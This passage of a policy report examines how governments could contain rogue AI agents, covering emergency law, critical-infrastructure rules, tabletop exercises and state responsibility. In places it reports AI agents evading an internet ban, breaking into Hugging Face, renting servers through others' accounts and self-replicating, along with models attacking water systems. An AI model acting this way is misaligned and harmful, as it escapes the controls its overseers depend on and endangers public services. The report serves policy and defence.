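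Measures under China's Emergency Response Law must be proportionate, and local governments must report their emergency decisions to the standing committee of the local people's congress. In practice, this oversight is much weaker than a vote in the British Parliament or an appeal to an independent court. Weaker oversight lets officials stop a dangerous system faster, but it also makes it easier for them to use AI as a pretext for silencing people.

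China also lacks direct control over foreign developers, but its internet regulator can have a generative AI service from abroad blocked if it breaks Chinese rules. Blocking protects users in China from the service but does not stop an agent that is already attacking Chinese networks.

Chinese officials have also dealt with risky agents without using emergency powers. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, spread quickly through technology companies and local governments in early 2026. The national cyber response centre warned that it might misunderstand its users and delete emails or important production data. Zhang and colleagues describe how central regulators moved to restrict it at state-owned firms and government agencies. An industry alliance also told organisations to shut down abnormal behaviour as soon as they found it. These measures worked on bodies that the state controls or can pressure,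 but private users running their own copies would have been harder to reach.

Guidance written specifically for AI emergencies is less forceful. The 2025 guidelines for generative AI services set out ten categories of incident and four levels of severity, and they cover AI-generated cyberattacks, model tampering and hidden backdoors. They recommend automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs, and they apply the four phases to service providers. But they are practice guidelines, and a provider's plan for its own service does not cover what officials should do about an agent that has left that service.

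Zhang and colleagues conclude that preparation for emergencies remains underdeveloped. In China, providers of public-facing generative AI services that could influence public opinion must register their models and pass a security assessment before release. The national standard for these services covers 31 risks, mainly concerning content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability. A February 2024 draft had mentioned AI that copies itself or writes malware. They also cite a survey in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published the results of their risk evaluations.

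The group would make registration depend on tests for dangerous capabilities and on a written policy for what the developer will do when a model reaches a given threshold. It also suggests that the authorities and computing providers jointly monitor for signs of a rogue AI copying itself. Because the registration process already exists, the proposals could take effect faster than a new law. They would do less about models that a developer uses only internally, because those are never registered.

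The conclusion is based on published rules and company statements, and Chinese agencies may have secret emergency plans. But such plans could not make up for the missing tests if developers had not tested their models.

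## What do critical-infrastructure rules require?

Security rules for critical infrastructure apply before an AI system escapes human control, whereas governments order shutdowns afterwards. The rules can keep an intruding system out of power stations, waterworks and hospitals. They can also keep those facilities running when an attack, or the government's response to it, cuts off a network or AI model they use.

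Lawmakers wrote nearly all of these rules with human hackers, storms and equipment failures in mind. That focus matters less for keeping intruders out, because an AI agent with a stolen password gets in the same way a person does. The bigger gaps concern services that have come to depend on a model and AI that operators have chosen to install.

### Strict rules for the grid, lighter ones for water

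The strictest American rules cover the high-voltage power system. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation writes the reliability standards, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them, and a company that breaks them can face penalties of more than $1 million a day for each violation. Companies must put a controlled electronic boundary around important control systems, change default passwords, keep logs, test their recovery plans and be able to cut off a vendor's remote session. The duties are lighter for systems whose loss would hardly affect the grid, and the standards mostly don't cover the local lines that serve homes.

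Robert Lee, chief executive of the industrial security company Dragos, told a press briefing on 20 November that such regulation had improved protection across the United States. According to a Japanese report carried by HeadTopics (2026), he added that power companies pass the cost on to their customers. Lee's company sells this kind of protection, but his point about funding matters because a small town's water utility has few customers to share the cost.

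Federal law requires much less of water utilities. Under America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018, systems that serve more than 3,300 people must assess the risks to their equipment, including computers, and prepare an emergency response plan. They must certify to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that they have done both. The act does not require specific protections or cover smaller systems.

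The federal HIPAA Security Rule requires hospitals to protect electronic health information, keep backups and plan for working in an emergency. It does not cover building machinery.

In the EU, NIS2 sets the same duties, including access control, backups and crisis management, for energy, water, health and digital infrastructure. It generally exempts organisations with fewer than 50 staff and a small turnover, though governments can include a small utility that is a region's only supplier. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive covers threats that are not purely digital, such as sabotage and floods. Governments had until 17 July 2026 to identify their critical entities. These entities' duties begin ten months after the government notifies them, so many will not apply before mid-2027.

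| Rule | Whom it binds | Keeping intruders out | Keeping services running | Does it address AI agents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US grid reliability standards | Owners and operators of the high-voltage power system | Boundaries, access control, logs | Tested recovery plans | No, only intrusion in general |
| America's Water Infrastructure Act | Water systems serving more than 3,300 people | A risk assessment | An emergency response plan | No |
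| HIPAA Security Rule | Hospitals, insurers and others that handle health data | Access control for patient data | Backups, emergency plan | No |
| NIS2 | Mostly medium and large operators in listed sectors | "Appropriate" security measures | Backups, crisis management | No, only intrusion in general |
| Critical Entities Resilience Directive | Operators that a government designates | Physical protection, staff checks | Continuity and alternative supplies | No |
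| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Providers and users of AI that serves as a safety component | Protection of the AI itself | Human oversight, fail-safe design | Yes, if the agent is a safety component; from 2 December 2027 |
| Joint guidance on AI in control systems (2025) | Nobody; voluntary | Limits on the AI's access | Fallback to ordinary controls | Yes, by name |
| CI Fortify (2026) | Nobody; voluntary | Isolation of vital systems | Manual operation, recovery | No |

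In May 2026, CISA announced CI Fortify, a programme to prepare operators to work while cut off from other networks. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the programme to matter even though it isn't binding (*CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*, 2026). After an incident, an insurer or a court could ask why an operator had ignored a published federal baseline. That gives large companies with legal departments a real incentive to follow it, though the incentive is probably weak for a town council.

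### Agents that operators install themselves

An AI agent may be inside a control system because the operator put it there. In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries, including CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate, published advice on this in *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps, valves and turbines. The agencies explicitly cover AI agents and write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

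The agencies' main technical recommendation is to send data out of the control network to the AI without giving the AI a standing connection back in. A model that predicts when a pump will fail, for example, needs only the pump's readings. If an AI system does control equipment, the agencies want a person to approve important actions, and they want operators to set limits beyond which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. They also want the AI's actions logged under its own identity. The Stop Rogue AI Act's proposed standards would also address how to tell AI agents apart from people.

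Stix and colleagues make a more general case for such limits in their 2025 playbook on loss of control. Their framework covers the setting in which an organisation uses an AI system, the tools and resources the system can reach, and the actions it is permitted to take. Managers at a waterworks might let an agent help with maintenance but not with chemical dosing. They might give it a copy of the sensor data but no internet connection, and let it draft a repair order that an engineer has to sign. These limits are attractive because a utility can impose them today without knowing whether the model is well behaved, which nobody can yet establish reliably.

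Permission limits work only if something other than the model enforces them. In July, OpenAI's agents got around a ban on internet access. Having no cable between an agent and the dosing pumps would be a strong safeguard, unlike a written instruction not to touch them. An agent that must wait for a signature also saves less labour, so operators will be tempted to relax the limits once it has been right a few hundred times.

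The EU will make part of this compulsory. The AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Makers of these systems must build in logging, protection against attack and a way for a person to halt them safely. Operators must assign competent people to oversee them. These rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. They will not cover some agents, because an assistant that schedules repairs is probably not a safety component, even if it has a password to the control network.

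By comparison, there is little advice on coping with the loss of a model. The agencies warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment without it, and they recommend training people to check its output with other sensors or their own senses. Few binding rules cover the sudden loss of a supplier's model. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act comes close by requiring banks to have exit plans for the computer services behind their critical functions, but these plans are normally designed for months of notice, and an emergency shutdown order would give hours at most.

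### An intrusion at a water utility

A hypothetical utility supplies a town of 8,000 people and has three technical employees, the upper end of the typical range for a small utility according to MeriTalk's *Compute Demand Raises Stakes for Water Utility Cybersecurity* (2026). One evening, an AI agent uses a stolen password to get into the utility's office network.

The utility is invented, but two attacks in 2026 show how each stage might happen. In January an unknown attacker used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models against the water utility serving Monterrey, Mexico. In July attackers disrupted the controllers of American water systems, including more than 30 systems in Minnesota on 26 and 27 July. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that intelligence agencies had not definitively concluded that Iran was responsible for the Minnesota attack, though security researchers suspected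 an Iran-linked group.

Segmentation, the division of a network into separate parts, determines how far an AI agent can get. The Monterrey attacker had shown no interest in control systems and only asked Claude to explore the office network. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports that within hours the model identified a server linking the offices to the industrial equipment as valuable. Dragos notes that this usually takes a person much longer by hand.

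A power company would have to keep an important link of this kind behind a controlled boundary. NIS2 requires appropriate protection but doesn't prescribe a method, and the American water act requires only that the utility has assessed the risk. In CI Fortify guidance written with CISA and other partners, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) wants vital control systems to share no switches, routers or servers with the office network. It accepts separation by software settings only as a temporary measure. Physical separation matters more against AI agents, because an agent with administrator rights can change a setting in seconds but cannot plug in a cable.

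The next requirement is access control. The server in Monterrey had a login page with a single password. Claude studied the manufacturer's documentation, compiled a list of default and likely passwords, and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos saw no further sign that the attacker had breached the control systems. It is encouraging that a precaution as ordinary as a password stopped a fast, automated attack.

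Many American utilities lacked that precaution. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* describes controllers connected to mobile modems and left open to the public internet, often with default or weak passwords. The attackers locked staff out by changing the passwords and network addresses. An attacker who finds such a controller can reach it without going through the office network. CISA warned even well-protected organisations to check for modems installed by vendors or contractors.

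The grid standards require companies to change default passwords, and NIS2 lists access control and, where appropriate, multi-factor authentication. For water systems, the United States offers advice. FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) recommends taking controllers off the internet and turning their key switches to "run", which blocks changes to the program. On some controllers the switch uses a physical key, so a remote attacker cannot turn it.

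The FBI and EPA point out that when one contractor sets up many utilities in a similar way, an attacker who gets into one can get into others the same way. A person has to try the contractor's customers one at a time, but many agents sharing their findings, as OpenAI's did in July, could try them all in a night.

The speed of AI agents makes the monitoring rules look more dated than the others. Companies must review a summary or sample of the logs from the most important grid systems at least every 15 days, although they also need automatic alerts for some events. The agents' entire break-in at Hugging Face took three days. A newer grid standard requires companies to monitor traffic inside the protected network, but it takes effect in stages from 2028. American water law has no such requirement, and a water utility with three employees cannot watch its network around the clock.

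Dragos concludes that firewalls and passwords are no longer enough and that utilities also need to monitor their control networks. Dragos sells such monitoring, and in the case it describes, a password withstood the attack. But the conclusion is sound for any intruder that does get through, because someone has to notice it before the pumps stop. In Braham, Minnesota, the stoppage seems to have been the first sign of the attack. IBTimes UK's *Minnesota Water Systems Targeted in 'Coordinated Cyberattack'* reports that the city announced at 9.34 a.m. that its water plant had gone offline for an unknown reason, and confirmed a cyberattack at 11.25.

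Once the controls are gone, the town's water depends on manual operation. South St Paul lost some automated controls on the same morning, but its staff kept water and wastewater running through contingency procedures. Elsewhere, the FBI and EPA received reports of flooding and of lost pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into pipes. The damage depended partly on whether the utility could switch to manual control. The 2018 act requires utilities to have an emergency plan but not to rehearse it. Gas pipelines face a stricter rule. Hammer notes in *The Password Was Still the Factory Default* that federal regulations require pipeline operators to have a rehearsed fallback to manual operation.

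The CI Fortify guidance sets out how an operator could disconnect before it loses control. Its example, a fictitious power transmission company, has five steps:

1. Block remote workers from the control systems.
2. Block remote access from the company's own premises.
3. Cut all links between the office and control networks.
4. Cut the less important links to other control networks.
5. Isolate the vital systems completely.

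The company defines the trigger for each step in advance and keeps the plan on paper. It should also test all its vital systems together, because testing them one at a time can miss a shared dependency, such as a clock or login service.

A gradual plan suits a threat that builds up over days. An AI agent could get through several of the plan's stages before three employees had agreed on the first step, so a small utility would do better to rehearse one action, disconnecting everything, and authorize whoever is on duty to take it. That person will sometimes disconnect over a false alarm, but at a plant where staff can run the pumps by hand, this costs some overtime, much less than the damage from a flooded street.

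The problem is harder when many towns need help at once. Small utilities rely heavily on contractors, and the Australian Signals Directorate expects operators in a crisis to compete for the same vendors, fuel, chemicals and incident responders. Three people can run a plant by hand for a few days, but probably not for a month.

Restoration takes the longest. At least one organisation hit in July found altered control programs at several sites. The FBI and EPA therefore advise utilities to check backups for malicious instructions before loading them, and to wipe any other device the intruder may have reached. Grid companies must test recovery plans for their more important systems at least every 15 months. NIS2 requires backup management and disaster recovery, while American water utilities have only their general emergency plans.

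An AI intruder could make this stage worse by leaving many different footholds. In Monterrey, Claude wrote a 17,000-line attack program with 49 modules and kept revising it during the intrusion, so investigators could not have searched for one fixed version. Isolation also creates risks, because disconnected systems miss security updates and staff who transfer files on USB sticks may bring in malicious code. The utility has to deal with both problems before it reconnects.

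None of this shows that an agent acting alone could bring down a water system today. Dragos had not seen that level of capability in real attacks on industrial systems, and people directed the operation in Mexico. The security company Frenos found that three leading commercial models produced workable plans for attacking simulated water and power systems in about 90 per cent of attempts. But the researchers gave the models the information, and Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* notes that some plans left out critical steps or assumed access the model did not have. The July break-in at Hugging Face suggests that agents can overcome some of these gaps by trying repeatedly, though breaking into web servers is a different task from running a treatment plant.

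### Data centres as shelter and target

Data centres are critical infrastructure, and they are also where a rogue AI is most likely to run. NIS2 requires data centres and cloud firms to plan for attacks and equipment failures so that their customers' services continue. These measures protect whatever the customers are running. For example, generators that keep a hospital's records available during a blackout will also keep a rogue AI running in the same data centre.

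The two roles are compatible if the operator can switch off one customer without disturbing the rest. NIS2 does not expressly require operators to be able to do this. A rule could oblige data centres to keep a current record of which servers, power feeds and network connections serve each customer, and to practise disconnecting a single customer. Operators would then be able to obey a government direction faster and with less risk to other customers.

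Data centres also depend on the utilities that are easiest to attack. Philip Stupak, a former US assistant national cyber director, told an October conference that small rural water districts may supply data centres while lacking the staff to defend themselves, according to MeriTalk. Participants suggested that data-centre companies should help pay for the utilities' security. This seems fair, since the companies would soon suffer if the cooling water stopped.

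Several proposals would make cloud firms check who their customers are, much as banks do. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud firms verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train large AI models that could assist cyberattacks. The rule was still a proposal at the end of 2025. In 2023 the researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim suggested a broader scheme in which firms would identify any customer who used more than a set amount of computing power and report high-risk cases to the government.

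Identity checks would make it harder for an agent to rent servers in a false name. They would also save time in an emergency, because the host could tell officials whom to call. But an agent can get around them by using somebody else's account. One of OpenAI's agents did much the same in July through a customer of Modal, and the agent in the leased-servers example uses its own firm's account. In both cases, the host would have found a real company in good standing when it checked.

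The threshold is also hard to set. Egan and Heim were concerned with training frontier models. Running a copy takes far less computing power, so a threshold high enough to exempt ordinary customers would also miss the copy. Lowering it would burden thousands of small businesses and raise privacy concerns. Checking for unusual behaviour, such as an old account that suddenly rents processors in four regions, would probably catch more than repeating identity checks.

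### Is resilience worth the money?

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a RAND paper, makes an economic case for preparing for AI accidents. It builds on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", that some failures are inevitable in systems whose parts are complex and tightly connected. AI agents add speed and unpredictability to such systems, so Jackson expects damaging AI incidents to become a regular expense. A country's net gain from AI is then the benefit minus that expense, so a country that adopts AI later but copes better with accidents could end up ahead of one that rushed.

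The argument does not assume that AI will try to seize power, so it should be useful to officials who doubt that it will. But Jackson develops it through hypothetical scenarios about nations and companies, which can keep what they gain. A town that pays for separate networks, by contrast, also protects the wider economy, but its own customers pay the whole bill, so such towns will spend too little if left to themselves.

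Gruetzemacher gives a different reason to invest, arguing that people do not need to outsmart a superior AI if they build systems on physical and mathematical limits that it cannot overcome. Examples are shutdown controls for energy plants that only a person on site can operate, and autonomous machines that run only with a cryptographic authorisation built into their hardware. He also wants societies to have reserves of food and medicines and duplicate power supplies so that they can withstand the containment measures themselves. Officials are more likely to order a network shutdown in time if they know that the water supply will continue.

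This second point seems the strongest argument for resilience, because resilience helps whether the event is an accident, an attack or a false alarm. His suggestion that strong preparations would deter a hostile AI is weaker. Deterrence works only on a system that weighs its chances of a takeover, and there is no evidence that July's agents did.

The American record on water cybersecurity gives reasons to doubt Gruetzemacher's claim that resilience is "politically tractable". In 2023 the EPA told states to include cybersecurity in their routine inspections of water systems. Three states and two industry associations challenged this in court, and the agency withdrew the instruction that October. Adding cybersecurity to inspections was a far smaller demand than requiring physically separate networks or duplicate power supplies.

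According to Hammer, the EPA reported in May 2024 that over 70 per cent of the water systems it had inspected since September 2023 were violating basic requirements. The violations included unchanged default passwords, one login shared by the whole staff, and former employees who still had access. The figure covers only systems the EPA chose to inspect, and some violations were gaps in paperwork, so it does not give the failure rate for all of the country's roughly 50,000 community systems. The smallest systems, which the 2018 act exempts, may well be worse.

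In November 2023, attackers exploited a factory-set password at a water station near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. The July 2026 attackers found similar weaknesses, which utilities had evidently not fixed despite nearly three years of warnings. Support for minimum standards and more funding grew after the July attacks, according to *What we know so far about the hacking campaign against US water systems* (Jones, 2026). In October, the commentators Franklin Kramer, Robert Butler and Melanie Teplinsky called for stronger defences at large utilities and hands-on help for small ones, with federal support for both, in *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (2026).

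Some of that help has begun. In August, Texas and the White House launched a program that gives participating utilities free assessments, repairs and defensive tools. *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help* (Geller, 2026) reports that a new group began connecting rural utilities in those states with free assistance in November. However, voluntary help tends to reach the utilities that ask for it, and a manager who does not know the pump house has a modem is unlikely to ask.

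A short list of compulsory measures would be a better start than extending the full grid standards to every town. Taking controllers off the public internet, replacing default passwords and rehearsing a day of manual operation would have prevented much of what happened in July or made it less severe. An inspector could check all three in one visit. They would also cost much less than rebuilding a network, though a utility with one technician would still need someone else to pay for them.

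## How have officials decided in exercises?

No government has had to decide whether to shut down a rogue AI, so the nearest evidence of how officials would decide comes from tabletop exercises. Players receive briefings about an invented crisis, discuss what to do and give their reasons. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise closest to this subject, "Robot Insurgency", which RAND ran four times over two months starting in spring 2025.

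### An attack that nobody could explain

Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation. The players acted as members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the President on security, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. After an expert briefed them on the crisis, the players discussed courses of action that, in the scenario, their staffs had drawn up. They then made a recommendation to the President. RAND set the scenario 12 to 18 months in the future and told the players to assume that technology and politics would otherwise be much the same.

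In the first turn, a huge cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants across the United States. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and the intelligence agencies cannot say who is responsible.

The second turn takes place a week later. The players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack, have since spread through computer systems worldwide, and are taking over factories, among other things. The agents do not communicate with anyone, and nobody knows their goals.

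| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former US government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former US government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts from RAND and elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts from RAND and elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 |

Current or former officials made up 17 of the 50 players, and only the fourth group consisted entirely of them. The results therefore reflect the views of policy analysts at least as much as those of people who have served in government. RAND says it invited players from the departments of War, State, the Treasury and Commerce and from the intelligence community. It does not list Energy, Homeland Security or Justice, although those departments would have to give or seek most of the orders available under current law.

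### Mobilising against China or asking for its help

In every run the players discussed who was behind the attack, because the right response depended on who it was. They considered an attack by China an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, Washington and Beijing would have to lock down networks together before the agents spread further. The players thought it would be very difficult to mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation at the same time.

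Players also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses and disruptive preventive measures. That uncertainty is greatest in the first days, when officials also know least about the culprit. If they wrongly suspected China, a mobilisation could be under way before they learned the truth, and China would then have good reason to distrust a request for help.

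In RAND's exercise, players learn what was behind the incident in the second turn, after a week has passed in the story. Hugging Face learned what was behind its own incident in July 2026 only because OpenAI came forward. No developer could have done that for a model with published weights, so officials facing such a model might have to choose a response without ever finding out.

The players therefore looked for measures that would be right whatever the cause, which Smith and colleagues call "no-regret" options:

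- strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and of military assets, such as command and communications systems
- isolating data centres that might be compromised
- making plans to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and self-driving vehicles.

Officials could start on the first and third at any time. Isolating data centres is a harder decision because it cuts off their customers even if the suspicion turns out to be wrong. Its legal basis may also depend on the cause. A president who suspected China could invoke the wartime power over cable networks in the first turn. In the second, on learning that the agents were acting for nobody, the president would lose much of that justification, and isolating the data centres might be unlawful even though it would still make sense.

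### What the players lacked

All four groups wanted to shut down infected machines and disconnect infrastructure before the attack reached it, but all questioned whether the United States could do this on a large scale. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable or whether anyone could switch off only those. To identify infrastructure to protect, they resorted to the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors, which does not specify which plants to disconnect first. They also asked how each emergency measure would affect the economy and people's lives.

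A targeted shutdown would need the cooperation of the companies that build, sell and run the machines, some of them abroad. Some players suggested physical switches, since a compromised machine might ignore a command sent to its software. Two groups discussed what the government should have done beforehand, and worried about the security and civil-rights implications of putting a shutdown switch into so many networked products. Cutting the electricity would not require switches, but Colgan and colleagues doubt officials could do that in time.

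The other main gap was in analysing AI models quickly. The players wanted to find out where the agents came from, whether the attack was an accident and how to counter it. Some suggested capturing a copy of the model to study. But most people with the skills to do this work for private companies, and the government would depend on the owners of the affected networks for information about what the agents were doing. The players could not decide whether to build a government team or arrange a partnership with AI developers. July's events support a partnership, although a developer whose logs would explain an attack may also have the most to lose from sharing them.

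In the second turn, all four groups wanted backup systems for critical infrastructure and a back channel to China, which the two governments agreed to set up in September 2026. They also wanted to strike back at the agents, with proposals ranging from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Vermeer, a co-author of the exercise report, almost rules out such weapons in his RAND paper. One group pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks, so officials would need another way to talk to companies and allies. Many players thought agents that had spread this far might be nearly impossible to stop.

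Two groups discussed what to tell the public, and neither could agree on what people should do. Some players wanted civilians to help, possibly by destroying dangerous machines. Others feared civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

Some of these gaps have little to do with AI. RAND's *Inverted Rook* (2026) describes a war game in which attacks on American infrastructure accompany a war with China. It warns that officials may not know at first whether the failures are deliberate or coincidental, and recommends clarifying federal authority in advance. Doing so would also be useful in an AI crisis.

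All four groups recognised that they needed a response plan. Players in Washington had also noticed that they lacked one during an April 2025 simulation, which began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI developer. "There is nothing in place—no plan, no manual," one of them, Peter Huang, said afterwards, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025). Writing a plan that covered every threat also seemed impossible to him. Officials could still write down who decides, which companies to call and how to verify an order, because none of that depends on predicting what the AI will do.

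### Four runs and a script

This kind of exercise is good at exposing missing plans and unclear roles. If experienced officials ask for a list of vulnerable systems and nobody in the room knows of one, the problem is probably real, even if only a few groups have done the exercise. This finding is somewhat less certain because some departments were absent, and someone from Homeland Security might have known of a better list.

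The exercise cannot show whether a shutdown would have worked, because the players only talked about it. It also cannot show how often officials would choose one, because Smith and colleagues report in how many runs an idea came up but generally not how many players supported it, and RAND made small changes to the scenario between runs. The notetakers also recorded needs that the discussion only implied, so some entries on the list of missing capabilities are partly RAND's interpretation. Many of the players were chosen because they worked on AI policy or took an interest in it, so a real cabinet might take longer to accept that no person was behind the attack.

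An exercise's set-up can also influence the result. RAND wrote the second turn in advance, so a group that recommended mobilising against China never had to face China's reaction. War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* describes a game in which AI models played out a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states. They found peaceful ways out until the designers told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms, after which they launched nuclear strikes. The designers ran only a few games, and the players were AI models, so this is no guide to how officials behave. But RAND's players also had a set task, recommending a response to the President, and that probably made waiting for better evidence less attractive.

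Repeating such games helps only to a degree. RAND's *Infinite Potential* synthesis on loss of control draws on 26 games, but they are spread across five scenarios. Slow attribution also troubled players in the *Infinite Potential* games on "societal warfare", in which China exploits American anger about AI. This suggests that the problem is not limited to one scenario, although RAND designed both. Smith and colleagues have a more promising idea, which is to run Robot Insurgency again and give the players a capability they lacked, such as rapid attribution. If the players then made different decisions, RAND would have better evidence about which capabilities are worth paying for.

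### A national champion in trouble

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three sessions about a different crisis. RAND Europe, the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, held them in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members, whereas most players in Robot Insurgency did not work in government.

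The story concerns FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model whose developer has received money and political support from the government. Criminals are using the model for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable model with published weights and few safety restrictions. This is misuse, since people direct the attacks, but the officials had to decide whether it was an emergency and what they could make the developer do, much as they would in a loss of control.

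In all three sessions, officials spent time they could have used to respond debating when AI-enabled attacks stop being a routine operational problem and become a national crisis. They wanted governments to agree on thresholds in advance. The Medicare case suggests that the lack of thresholds also delays responses outside exercises.

Acting against the developer was awkward because the government had backed it. Ministers would have had to admit a failure of oversight and accept the political and economic consequences of acting against a strategic asset. They also had no independent way to assess the model, so they relied on whatever the developer chose to tell them. The officials thought public funding and government contracts could partly solve this by requiring developers to share more information before anything went wrong. This seems practical and needs no emergency law, but it works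 only on companies that want the funding or contracts.

In the second turn, officials lost even that leverage, because they could not put pressure on everyone who had downloaded the rival model. They had to concentrate on the possible victims, but found that their agencies had never assessed how exposed critical infrastructure was to such attacks, so they could not tell which systems to protect first. For public communication, they considered specific, practical advice to the most exposed organisations more useful than a general warning or silence.

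Officials also disagreed about whether to share intelligence on the threat only with a few trusted allies or more widely, possibly even with adversaries. This is a milder version of the American players' dilemma over China. International negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis, so officials wanted arrangements governments could activate quickly.

Shamir and colleagues' summary describes what the three sessions had in common but does not compare the countries, so it provides no evidence on whether French ministers, for example, would protect a national champion for longer than Dutch ones.

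### Exercises that governments ran themselves

Governments have organised AI exercises of their own, mostly about more familiar kinds of cyberattack. CISA's partnership with industry held the first American one in June 2024, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). More than 50 experts from US agencies, other governments and companies spent four hours at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. The exercise focused on how officials and companies would share information about current threats. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise* lists similar aims, such as improving information sharing and response plans, and does not mention ordering a company to stop a model. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, prepared a crisis exercise for the AI Action Summit on 11 February 2025. The attackers'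 targets in that exercise included AI systems, according to ANSSI's *AI & Cyber* (2025).

OpenAI took part in the 2024 exercise, a four-hour session with officials in Virginia. Its handling of the Medicare breach suggests that it still lacked a reliable procedure for warning governments elsewhere.

The US Army has used exercises to work out how to use AI agents more. On 27 April 2026, it brought 14 senior cybersecurity executives from companies including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft to the Pentagon for a half-day exercise about a war in the Pacific, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026). Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* (2026) reports that the Army was afterwards considering more autonomy for its defensive agents, especially in wartime, and a "risk continuum" policy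 on how far people should stay involved.

In each Robot Insurgency run, at least some players also wanted AI to defend against AI. Defensive AI could help because a person who has to approve every step may be too slow to stop an agent. But a defensive agent could itself escape control, like Vermeer's hunter AI, and in the first turn of RAND's scenario nobody would know which agents were attacking and which were defending. The Army and RAND could learn from combining their scenarios.

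### What the AI companies are planning for

AI companies also prepare for a catastrophe, but much of their planning reported in the autumn of 2026 concerns its political consequences. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are privately working through what would happen if the public and politicians turned against them. They expect a large event to trigger this, most likely a cyberattack that cuts people off from banking, the internet or even power and water. Agents that escaped from a test might cause it, or someone might misuse a model that was already available.

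The planners assume Democrats would then try to shut down AI quickly and would run into difficulties. Many members of Congress know little about the technology, a sudden halt to AI investment could damage the economy, and anyone can already download capable open-weight models. The companies are responding mainly by briefing members of Congress now, to influence the laws politicians turn to after a disaster. Many industry insiders told Curi they expected a major event within six to 12 months. This reflects the mood in the industry, but it is an impression from unnamed people that no one can check.

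An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company's teams "work through a range of potential scenarios" and do not treat them as inevitable. OpenAI may well practise the technical response too, but the statement included no scenarios or results. Anthropic declined to comment.

The briefings could help, because officials who understand the technology will waste less time in an emergency. They could also leave Congress dependent on the companies' view of the risks, much as the European officials depended on FlowGPT's developer. They leave open the practical questions that RAND's players raised about what the government could switch off and how fast. A joint drill would settle some of them. CISA could call each developer's duty staff one night without warning, ask them to suspend a test account, and time how long it took.

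## What does international law say when an AI system crosses borders?

RAND's players wanted to know who was behind the attack before they chose a response. Governments also have a legal reason to find out, because much of what a state may do to computers in another country depends on whether that country has broken international law.

Suppose an American company rents servers in Iceland to run an agent that looks for flaws in customers' software. Without instructions from anyone, the agent uses a stolen password to enter the network of the company that runs Chile's power grid. On the first day it only copies files, but on the second it starts testing commands that could disconnect substations. The Chileans can trace the traffic to an Icelandic data centre, but they do not know whose agent it is or what it is trying to do.

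### Whose conduct is it?

A state is responsible for an act if the act counts as the state's own conduct (known as attribution) and breaches one of its international obligations. The main rules are in the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a set of articles by the UN's expert body on international law. Courts and governments treat most of the articles as a statement of the general law, though the articles are not a treaty.

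Whatever a government department or an army does in its official role counts as the state's conduct, even if it exceeds its authority or ignores instructions. If the US Army had been running the agent as part of its cyber defences, the United States could not avoid responsibility by saying that nobody had sent the agent to Chile.

Most scholarship on autonomous systems deals with this easier case. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) argues that the rule applies directly when a state organ fields a system, whether a person or the system carried out the individual action. The legal scholar Pacholska likewise finds that military AI raises no unique issues for state responsibility, though it complicates individual responsibility. In *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities*, a paper for the Australian Army's research centre, Haataja treats such systems as tools that people use,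 to be judged mainly by their effects.

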